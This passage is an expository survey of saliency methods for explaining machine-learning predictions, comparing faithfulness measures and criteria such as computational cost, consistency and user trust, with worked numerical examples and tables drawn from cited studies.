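# Computational cost, consistency and user trust as criteria for judging saliency methods

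## What saliency methods compute and what faithfulness means

A saliency method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input for its influence on one of the model's outputs. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a review is to be positive, returns 0.9 for the two-word review "Never dull". A saliency method then returns one number for "never" and one for "dull", and this pair is a saliency map. For a photograph, the map has one number per pixel or patch, and software usually draws it as a heatmap. For a loan application stored as a row in a table, it has one number per column. Many papers call this "feature attribution".

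Researchers mostly judge saliency methods by faithfulness, the degree to which a saliency map reflects what drove the model's output. They also consider how much computation a map requires, whether it stays the same when it should, and whether its readers trust the model as much as they should. Papers often describe a trade-off between these other criteria and faithfulness. Whether that makes sense depends on what the methods compute and what a faithfulness score measures.

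The simplest method erases one word at a time and records how far the output falls. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the score of word $i$ as

$$f_c(x_{1:n}) - f_c(x_{1:n \mid x_i=0})$$

Here $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$, the $x_i$ are word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model), and setting $x_i=0$ replaces word $i$'s embedding with zeros. Suppose the classifier returns 0.9 for "Never dull", 0.1 for "dull" alone, 0.4 for "never" alone and 0.5 for an empty review. Erasing "never" then lowers the output by 0.8, and erasing "dull" lowers it by 0.5. The positive score for "dull" makes some sense, because "never" without it isn't praise. But "dull" by itself lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, so a negative score would also be defensible.

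### Gradient methods

A gradient method uses derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and so needs access to the model's internals. The plain gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})$$

which measures how fast the output changes when input $i$ changes by a tiny amount. An embedding has many dimensions, so for a word the gradient is a vector, and its length serves as the score. The calculation draws no random samples.

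Gradient times input takes the dot product of that gradient with the input itself:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \cdot x_i$$

Gradient-times-input also draws no random samples. Bastings and Filippova explain that the gradient is multiplied by the input because a model can be sensitive to a position in the sentence even if the actual word there contributed little. In a linear model, the product is exactly the contribution of feature $i$ to the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the multiplication causes a problem for images. If black has the value zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

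Both scores can also miss an input's influence entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though increasing $x$, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

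Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent information, such as a black image or all-zero embeddings. It averages the gradient over $m$ steps on the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

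In the example, with baseline 0 and five steps, the gradient is 1 at 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With infinitely many steps it would be 1. The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness, so developers can check whether $m$ is large enough. The method is deterministic once the baseline and number of steps are fixed. But the baseline has to be chosen, and a black one brings back the black-ball problem because $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel.

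SmoothGrad addresses a different trouble. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by so little that no person could see the change, and found that the derivatives at a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. They therefore average the gradient map $M_c$ over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\!\left(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. SmoothGrad does draw random samples. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and the looks were all they had to go on, since they regarded the quantitative evaluation of maps as an unsolved problem. The averaging does not cure the flat-function problem: at $x=2$ in the example above, with $\sigma = 0.2$, practically no noisy copy falls below 1, and the average gradient stays at zero.

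### Perturbation methods

A perturbation method changes or removes parts of the input and records how the output moves, so it works on models whose internals are out of reach. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a small linear model to the behaviour of the large one near a single input. It draws random versions of the input with some words missing (for images, with some patches greyed out), asks the model for its output on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Then it solves

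$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present in the version $z$, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of words in the explanation small. The coefficients of the fitted $g$ are the saliency scores.

The weighting can change the scores considerably. For "Never dull", with no penalty and weights of 4 for the full review, 2 for each single word and 1 for the empty review, the fit returns 0.5 for "never" and 0.2 for "dull". With equal weights, it returns 0.35 and 0.05. As the weights concentrate on the versions closest to the full review, the scores approach the 0.8 and 0.5 of plain erasure.

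Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to features. With $F$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

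The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. Adding "never" first moves the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it second moves the output from 0.1 to 0.9. Its value is therefore the average of −0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.35. The value of "dull" is the average of −0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.05. The two values sum to 0.4, the difference between the outputs for the full review and the empty one. The exact calculation involves no random draws, but it has to cover every subset of the features.

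KernelSHAP is the usual shortcut. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit like LIME's returns the Shapley values if the penalty is zero and the weight of a version with $|z'|$ of $M$ features present is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the full and empty versions of the input, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that the fit is exact only when it covers all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features. This is infeasible for more than a few features, so KernelSHAP then uses only some of the subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) formulates the method as a fit to randomly drawn masks. In ordinary use, KernelSHAP therefore relies on random sampling.

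Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing how to fill in missing features, because most models cannot run without them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three methods: using one fixed reference, averaging over a set of references, and averaging over inputs that match the known features. The last two give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, so one prediction can have several sets of Shapley values.

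RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, comes from *RISE* (2018). It covers an image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. In the notation of *Explaining by Removing* (2020),

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M)\cdot M_i\bigr]$$

where $M$ is the random mask, $M_i$ its value at pixel $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. To make a mask, RISE drops cells at random from a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount, so it is random through and through. Applied to "Never dull", with each word kept half the time, the formula gives 0.65 and 0.5. These are not on the same scale as the other scores: a word with no influence at all would get 0.475, the average of the four outputs, and not zero.

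Three methods that all start from the same four outputs have given "dull" scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and none of them contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it reflects what the model did. A map can easily be one without the other. For example, an edge detector is an image filter that traces outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) included one in a comparison of saliency methods because the filter's output resembles that of several real methods. Given a photograph of a ship, it marks the ship's outline, which is where a person would expect an image classifier to look. But the filter doesn't use the classifier at all. If the classifier had recognised the ship by the water around it,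 the filter would still produce the same picture, and anyone who read that picture as an explanation would be misled about the model.

An explanation can also look wrong and still be informative about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These scores are absurd as an account of the subject, but they were informative about the model because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A map with high scores on religious vocabulary would have looked far more plausible but hidden the classifier's reliance on words like "Posting".

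Checking plausibility requires only a person's judgement. Checking faithfulness is harder because nobody has the correct map to compare with. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between artefacts of altering the input, faults in the model and faults in the saliency method, so they turned to axioms. Most later work has kept to empirical tests and accepted that they measure faithfulness somewhat indirectly.

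### Three measures and a reversal

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out three widely used measures in common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicted, and let $R$ be the set of features that a map ranks highest, say the top two. Comprehensiveness deletes those features:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

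A large drop counts as faithful. Sufficiency deletes everything else:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here a small drop counts as faithful. For "Never dull", a map that puts "never" on top has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Infidelity uses the scores themselves and not just their order. It compares the change in output that a map $\phi$ predicts for a perturbation $I$ with the change that occurs, averaged over some distribution $\mu$ of perturbations:

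$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Low infidelity counts as faithful, but which of two maps scores better can depend on the choice of $\mu$. If the perturbations erase one word at a time, the erasure map (0.8, 0.5) has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley map (0.35, 0.05) has about 0.20. If erasing both words is added as a third, equally likely perturbation, the erasure map predicts a fall of 1.3 where the real fall is 0.4, and its infidelity rises to 0.27. The Shapley map predicts that fall exactly, and its infidelity drops to about 0.14.

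Between measures, Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank a pair of maps in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features that scores 20 when all are present. It scores 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with 2 and 3, 6 with 3 and 4, and 5 with 1 and 4. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three maps compete:

| Map | Scores of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
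|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Map B scores better than map C on sufficiency, because keeping B's top two features preserves 7 of the 20 points and keeping C's preserves 6. C scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting its top two features leaves features 1 and 2, which are worth only 1 point, while deleting B's leaves features 1 and 4, which are worth 5. Map A matches every single-feature drop exactly, so it has a perfect infidelity score under one-at-a-time removal, yet it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Erratic model behavior doesn't explain these disagreements, since adding a feature never lowers this model's score.

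### How reliable the scores are in practice

A constructed case proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show whether they happen with real models. The early evidence came from Tomsett and colleagues, who tested the reliability of faithfulness measures the way psychologists test questionnaires. They trained one small image classifier (86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs) and scored four saliency methods and the edge detector on 10,000 test images. One measure deleted pixels from most to least relevant, another deleted them in the opposite order, and a third correlated each pixel's saliency with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

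The rankings were inconsistent, changing with both the replacement colour and the order of deletion. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input ranked first if the deleted pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, and a relative of KernelSHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input ranked last, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suspect that this order of deletion favours any map with low scores on large areas of flat colour, because replacing those areas removes little information.

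Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a measure ranks the methods alike from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are commonly considered unreliable. Without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually steady, the highest value was 0.37. The correlation measure hardly agreed with most-relevant-first deletion (between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the method) and disagreed slightly with least-relevant-first deletion. These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such measures can fail.

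Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a related problem in a much newer kind of model, a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches of the scan in order of saliency and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower area counts as more faithful. When they replaced the deleted patches with black, the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random ordering scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished saliency maps from noise. When they instead blocked the deleted patches inside the transformer's attention computation, the random ordering scored 0.512, the two best methods 0.336 each and the rest about 0.41. The black patches probably distorted the first test because their value lay far outside anything in the scans, so the model was reacting to the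 unusual input as much as to the missing evidence. Bastings and Filippova had raised the same worry about erasure tests on text.

The two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, also swapped ranks depending on the replacement and on whether the score covered the whole curve or only the first 30% of deletions. Their confidence intervals overlap every time, so the swaps may not reflect a real difference. Most class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases but still got quite different faithfulness scores. This finding seems more reliable, and it means that plausibility did not predict faithfulness. The study covers one task and one architecture, with a classifier that is right 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns the model as it is, however accurate. That seems right, but it does not tell us whether stronger models would yield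 the same ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these are mostly disagreements about what to measure, rather than failures of measurement. On their account, a faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of highlighted words can be read as different claims about the model. It may mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Either claim can be true without the other. Which one matters depends on how the explanation will be used, so better measurement can't settle it.

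American lenders must send people they turn down a notice stating the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to adopting one faithfulness measure, a correlation between replacing the named factors and improving the applicant's score. The official interpretation of the rules requires accurate reasons but prescribes no single method for selecting them, so the choice of measure still needs justification.

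This account fits the contrast between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well, but it fits the black patches less well. Hardly anyone wants to know how a model responds to intensities that no scan contains, so the patches look like a plain measurement defect. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be a matter of measurement in some settings and of meaning in others.

A claim that one saliency map is less faithful than another is incomplete unless it specifies the measure of faithfulness, including how many features are deleted and what replaces them. Suppose a developer chooses map B over map C because B is faster to produce, and B is less faithful than C by comprehensiveness but more faithful by sufficiency. The developer has then traded faithfulness for speed by the first measure, but gained both by the second.

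## How cost, consistency and trust came to be proposed as criteria

A developer who picks map B for its speed is treating computational cost as a criterion. Bastings and Filippova addressed a similar preference in 2020, when many researchers were using attention weights to explain language models. These weights set how much each word's internal representation contributes at a given point in the model's computation. The model already computes them to produce its output, so using them as an explanation takes almost no extra computation.

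Bastings and Filippova objected that attention weights cover only one point in the computation, when a word's representation may already contain information from other words. They took the user to be a developer who wants to know which words mattered most for a prediction. They argued that this developer needs a faithful answer, and that plausibility matters less because the model may not work the way people expect. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass (a run through the model in reverse) on top of the usual forward pass, which they consider "still extremely efficient".

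They argued that the difference in computational cost was too small to matter, rather than rejecting cost as a criterion. This argument works for methods that need a single gradient, but integrated gradients needs one for each step, and erasing the words of an $n$-word sentence one at a time takes $n+1$ forward passes. They had also left LIME out of their overview because it requires more computation, so they had already used cost to help decide which methods to discuss.

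### Five sets of criteria

In the same year, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, listed five properties and a way to measure each. The properties are faithfulness, agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important, two kinds of consistency, and "confidence indication". They also counted the arithmetic operations each method needed, but reported the count alongside the five properties rather than as a sixth.

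Confidence indication is the criterion closest to trust, a user's attitude that a system is reliable. It tests whether the model's confidence can be predicted from the gap between the saliency scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes. LIME, erasure and sampled Shapley values did best, as expected, because they compute saliency from changes in the model's confidence. But the test used a fitted statistical model to detect the signal, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice it.

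Later researchers proposed longer lists of criteria. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that had introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, and 22% included a study with people. To encourage broader testing, they proposed twelve properties, the "Co-12": correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness and "coherence" to mean plausibility.

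Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of those methods, and proposed a standard information sheet for each method, organised by ten attributes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected measures from 362 papers, sorted them into 41 groups and assigned the groups to seven desiderata: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They use "explanandum" for what is being explained, such as a prediction, and "explanans" for the information that explains it, such as a saliency map.

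| List | Faithfulness | Consistency | Cost | Nearest thing to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and Filippova | "the need for an explanation to accurately represent the reasoning of the model" | None | No definition; they count passes through the model | None |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Explanations are "faithful to the model's inner workings and not based on arbitrary choices" | Rationale consistency: models that reason alike about an input get similar scores. Dataset consistency: "whether instances with similar rationales also receive similar explanations" | Not on the list | Confidence indication: the scores reveal the model's confidence |
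| Nauta and colleagues | Correctness: "how faithful the explanation is w.r.t. the black box" | Consistency: "how deterministic and implementation-invariant the explanation method is". Continuity: "how continuous and generalizable the explanation function is" | Left out on purpose | Confidence: "the presence and accuracy of probability information in the explanation" |
| Boggust and colleagues | No single attribute; input, label and model sensitivity share the work | Determinism: whether a method "will always produce the same saliency map given a particular input, label, and model" | Computational efficiency: "how computationally intensive it is to produce the saliency map" | Perceptual correspondence: whether the signal people see reflects the features' importance |
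| Dembinsky and colleagues | Fidelity: the explanans should "reflect the model's true reasoning" | Consistency: "stable explanantia across repeated evaluations". Continuity: "similar explananda yield similar explanantia" | Efficiency: "compute the explanans efficiently and broadly" | None; only measures without human subjects |

Nauta and colleagues excluded run time from the Co-12 properties because it doesn't directly influence the quality of an explanation. A finished map is no less accurate for having taken an hour to compute, but run time can determine whether a user gets a map at all, so the Co-12 omit something important to that user.

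None of the five lists includes trust as a criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues consider studies with people the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help anyone, but they left them out because they were reviewing automatic measures. They also warn that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Saliency Cards discusses trust as a consequence. In one example, a researcher checks whether a model would decide differently if a person's race or age were different. If the saliency method doesn't reflect how the model responds to that change, the researcher may trust and deploy a discriminatory model.

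In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues separate the properties of a good explanation from the outcomes of using it, such as finding more bugs or making better decisions. Trust fits better among the outcomes, since the same saliency map can reassure one reader and alarm another. Computational cost is, strictly speaking, a property of the computation that produces the map. Consistency is a relation between maps, so checking it requires more than one. This may be why all three were hard to fit into lists of criteria that started from the single explanation.

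Researchers have also tested these properties very unevenly. Nauta and colleagues list 19 papers that compared explanations of slightly different inputs and only two that measured what they call consistency. In the later review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 18 of the 41 groups of measures directly address fidelity, two address consistency and one addresses efficiency. That count understates the attention paid to efficiency, because there are few ways to time a program. The one efficiency group, execution time, draws on 34 papers, while the two consistency groups draw on 11 and 6.

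### Words with several meanings

In Shapley theory, "efficiency" means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input, as 0.35 and 0.05 do for "Never dull". The term does not refer to speed, so KernelSHAP's scores are "efficient" even when they are slow to compute.

Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" is an axiom about a change of model. With $v$ for the old model's outputs and $v'$ for the new one's, it requires that

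$$\text{if } v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \ge v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \text{ for every } S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}, \text{ then } \phi'_i \ge \phi_i$$

If feature $i$ contributes at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Suppose the developer changes the sentiment classifier so that it returns 1 for "Never dull", up from 0.9, and leaves the other three outputs alone. Adding "never" to "dull" now raises the output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, and adding it to an empty review still lowers the output by 0.1. The Shapley value of "never" rises from 0.35 to 0.40, as the axiom requires. The axiom applies to exact Shapley values. A program that estimates them by random sampling can return different scores each time it runs on the same review, so a method proven to satisfy the axiom can still lack another kind of consistency, which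 Saliency Cards calls determinism.

Papers disagree even more about what "completeness" means. For integrated gradients, it means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, which is nearly the same property as Shapley "efficiency". Liao and colleagues use it for an explanation that covers everything the system takes into account, or that helps people understand many of its recommendations and not just one. Nauta and colleagues divide it into reasoning-completeness (how much of the model's internal workings an explanation describes) and output-completeness (how well it accounts for the model's output). They test output-completeness with measures closely related to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A method that fails what most papers call a faithfulness test could therefore score lower on completeness, but not on correctness,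 in their Co-12 framework.

People who read explanations sometimes use "efficiency" to mean how quickly they can understand one, which Liao and colleagues treat as part of comprehensibility. A map that is quick to compute can still be slow to understand, so cost below means only the time, memory and model evaluations needed to produce a map. Consistency means that maps stay the same when they should.

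### Whether any criterion is universal

Papers that evaluate saliency methods often present their criteria as tests, sanity checks or axioms, as if a good method had to pass them all. Boggust and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A saliency map is an abstraction of the model's behaviour. It can't be complete or wholly accurate in the way that a printout of the model's weights would be.
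2. Every saliency method must therefore keep some information about the model and sacrifice the rest.
3. The people who design methods make that choice with human goals in mind, such as a simple algorithm or a map that is easy to read.
4. Users differ in their expertise and in what they need to find out.
5. One set of choices is therefore unlikely to suit every user, context and task.

If this is right, a user may reasonably accept a method that does badly on a test with low priority for the task.

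The claim about abstraction is hard to deny. Even for "Never dull", the model has four outputs and the map has only two scores, 0.35 and 0.05, from which nobody could work out that "never" by itself lowers the output. However, the word "sacrifice" covers both leaving something out and getting something wrong. Every map has to leave things out, but that doesn't justify errors in what it includes.

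One reply is that faithfulness is a precondition for the other criteria. Atanasova and colleagues call it essential because people use these methods to explain a model's predictions, and Dembinsky and colleagues call it fundamental. The edge detector, for example, would beat many real saliency methods on cost, repeatability and appearance. But it ignores the model, so its speed is useless to someone who wants an explanation, and any trust it inspires is unfounded.

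Boggust and colleagues would answer that "faithfulness" is too broad to be a precondition, since methods commonly pass some faithfulness tests and fail others. They prefer to split it into narrower criteria. Input sensitivity is whether the map changes when, and only when, the input changes in ways that affect the model. Label sensitivity is whether the map changes when the user asks about another class, and model sensitivity is whether it changes when the model does. Someone who studies a fixed model might not need model sensitivity, and someone who only asks about one class might not need label sensitivity.

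The reply seems right that a map must meet some minimum standard of faithfulness, since a map that responds to none of these changes explains nothing to any user. Above that minimum, the argument from abstraction is stronger, and it fits the view of Shanklin and colleagues that the right measure of faithfulness depends on how someone will use the explanation. It is much less clear where the minimum lies. Setting it would require a test that everyone could rely on, and current faithfulness tests can rank the same methods in different orders.

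### What nine people called essential

Boggust and colleagues tried out their attributes in interviews with nine people: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Four came from the interviewers' professional network and five answered an open call. Each participant received a $30 gift card for a video interview of 30 to 60 minutes.

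Eight of the nine interviewees had used saliency methods before. The interviewers asked them how they chose a method, and all eight had been choosing by popularity. The interviewers then went through the ten attributes, asked them to rank the attributes by importance for their own work, and showed them sample cards. The radiologist had never used a saliency method, so the interviewers explained five of the attributes with chest X-rays and asked only about those.

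| Attribute | What it concerns | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the model does? | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Label sensitivity | Does it change with the class in question? | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Input sensitivity | Does it register the input changes that matter to the model? | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperparameter dependence | How much depends on settings the user must choose? | 3 | 6 | 0 |
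| Determinism | Is the map the same on every run? | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model agnosticism | Does the method work without access to the model's internals? | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Perceptual correspondence | Does the picture convey the scores without misleading artefacts? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Computational efficiency | How much computation does a map take? | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Semantic directness | How simple is it to say what a score means? | 2 | 3 | 4 |
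| Minimality | How few unnecessary features does the map highlight? | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No attribute was essential to everyone, and some preferences were opposed. The biologist wanted minimal maps because colleagues would otherwise have to make sense of perhaps hundreds of amino acids. One of the developers wanted less minimal maps because they feared a sparse one would hide a spurious feature. The radiologist was used to noise in medical images, so didn't expect a minimal map.

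Views on computational cost depended on the person's work. The two people who called it essential were a researcher who computes a map for every input in a dataset and the consultant, whose clients expect quick solutions. The five who called it unimportant included the biologist, who has plenty of computing power; a researcher who mostly works with small tables; and two developers who expect people to look at only a few maps at a time.

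The ratings also give some support to the idea that faithfulness is a precondition. People most often called the three sensitivity attributes, which stand in for faithfulness, essential. Seven of the eight people asked about them called at least one essential. The eighth, the biologist, called input and label sensitivity nice to have and model sensitivity unimportant. The biologist also doubted that current tests measure model sensitivity properly, since scrambling a layer of the network may change nothing important if that layer is redundant.

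One person with a good reason not to want minimal maps is enough to refute the claim that every user needs them, and more than one of the nine people interviewed had such a reason. But we can't estimate from these interviews how common any preference is. Seven of the nine study machine learning or build saliency methods, and none took part as someone affected by a model's decision, such as a patient or a loan applicant.

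What people prefer can also differ from what they need. Two of the developers called input sensitivity unimportant because they only work with data similar to the model's training data. They may be right, but the interviews didn't test whether they would draw worse conclusions from a method that lacked it. And since the interviewers supplied the ten attributes, we can't infer from these ratings how anyone would have ranked trust.

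### How the ranking shifts with the task

Liao and colleagues asked more people a similar question. Their list of twelve criteria includes neither computing cost nor trust. It does include faithfulness, stability (the explanation stays consistent for similar cases), uncertainty communication (the explanation reflects the system's confidence) and translucence (the explanation makes its own limits clear).

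They surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI, starting with 25 researchers who had published on the subject and asking them to pass the survey on. Each expert considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk that an offender will reoffend. The experts rated all twelve criteria on a five-point scale for each of up to six purposes. In a second survey, 32 crowd workers with investing experience rated the criteria for five of these purposes, all considering the investment application. These workers first did a short training task for each criterion and had to get at least half right.

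Averaged over both groups and all purposes, faithfulness came first with 4.31, barely ahead of translucence (4.27) and uncertainty communication (4.20). Stability was fourth with 4.05. The picture varied with the purpose:

| Purpose of the explanation | Faithfulness | Stability | Highest-rated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.97 | Faithfulness |
| Improving a model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 | Faithfulness |
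| Adjusting how a system behaves | 4.31 | 4.09 | Translucence, 4.46 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | Stability |
| Making a decision | 4.22 | 3.88 | Uncertainty communication, 4.31 |
| Judging what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | Comprehensibility, 4.24 |

Stability ranked first for learning about a subject but seventh for making a decision. Liao and colleagues suggest that people want stability when they are looking for patterns that hold beyond one case, whereas a decision usually concerns a single case. Faithfulness varied less, never ranking below fourth or scoring below 4 out of 5.

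Liao and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is critical but that people will compromise on it for some purposes. One expert explained a lower rating by saying that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers". But an explanation can leave out details and still be faithful, as in the argument from abstraction. Some of the apparent willingness to compromise on faithfulness may therefore be a wish for shorter explanations.

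The statistical evidence that experts' rankings depend on the purpose is also modest, with a p-value of 0.038, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The test statistic printed beside it is probably a misprint, because it duplicates the one for another effect and would imply a far smaller p-value. The application made no significant difference among the experts, and experts and crowd workers didn't differ significantly in how their rankings changed with the purpose. The samples were small, so these results are only weak evidence that no differences exist. The two groups did differ on particular criteria, such as personalised explanations, which the crowd workers gave 3.88 on average and the experts 3.14.

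People can also rate everything as important on a rating scale. Respondents to the survey didn't have to give up any faithfulness to get more stability, so the ratings don't show how much of one they would trade for the other. Liao and colleagues caution that people's opinions may not match how they behave when they use explanations.

This matters because they suggest turning the ratings into weights and giving each method a weighted total for each purpose. If the ratings for auditing were used directly as weights, faithfulness would make up only about 11% of the total weight, even though it is the top criterion. A method that scored 0 on faithfulness and 0.8 on everything else would get 0.72, while a method that scored 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.6 on everything else would get 0.63, so the auditor would choose the unfaithful method.

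Atanasova and colleagues put their five properties on a common scale and took an unweighted average for each method, so the property they call essential counted for a fifth of the score. For a transformer's classifications of long film reviews, randomly assigned saliency scores, included as a control, averaged 0.517, compared with 0.481 for sampled Shapley values and 0.323 for erasure. Perhaps some of the measures work badly on long texts, but a high average still doesn't guarantee that a map has anything to do with the model. A user who regards faithfulness as a precondition therefore has to check it separately before comparing methods on anything else.

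## Computational cost and what it buys

Once a saliency map is as faithful as its user requires, the user can consider how much computation it takes. The simplest measure is the number of passes through the model. A forward pass turns an input into an output, and a backward pass computes derivatives. Pass counts don't depend on the hardware, so they are a good starting point for comparing methods.

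Latency, the time one person waits for one map, matters most to a doctor with one scan on the screen. Throughput, the number of maps a computer produces per hour, matters to someone who wants statistics over a whole dataset, which Boggust and colleagues note can mean hundreds of thousands of maps for a single model. A method can't run at all on a computer with too little memory, and some methods must be trained once before they can produce any maps.

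Suppose a developer wants maps for 100,000 reviews of 200 words each, to find words that a sentiment classifier relies on too much. A forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a backward pass takes 20, and the computer runs one pass at a time. Classifying the reviews, without making any maps, takes about 17 minutes.

| Method, for an input of $p$ features | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time for 100,000 reviews |
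|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 50 minutes |
| SmoothGrad with $n$ noisy copies | $n$ | $n$ | 42 hours ($n=50$) |
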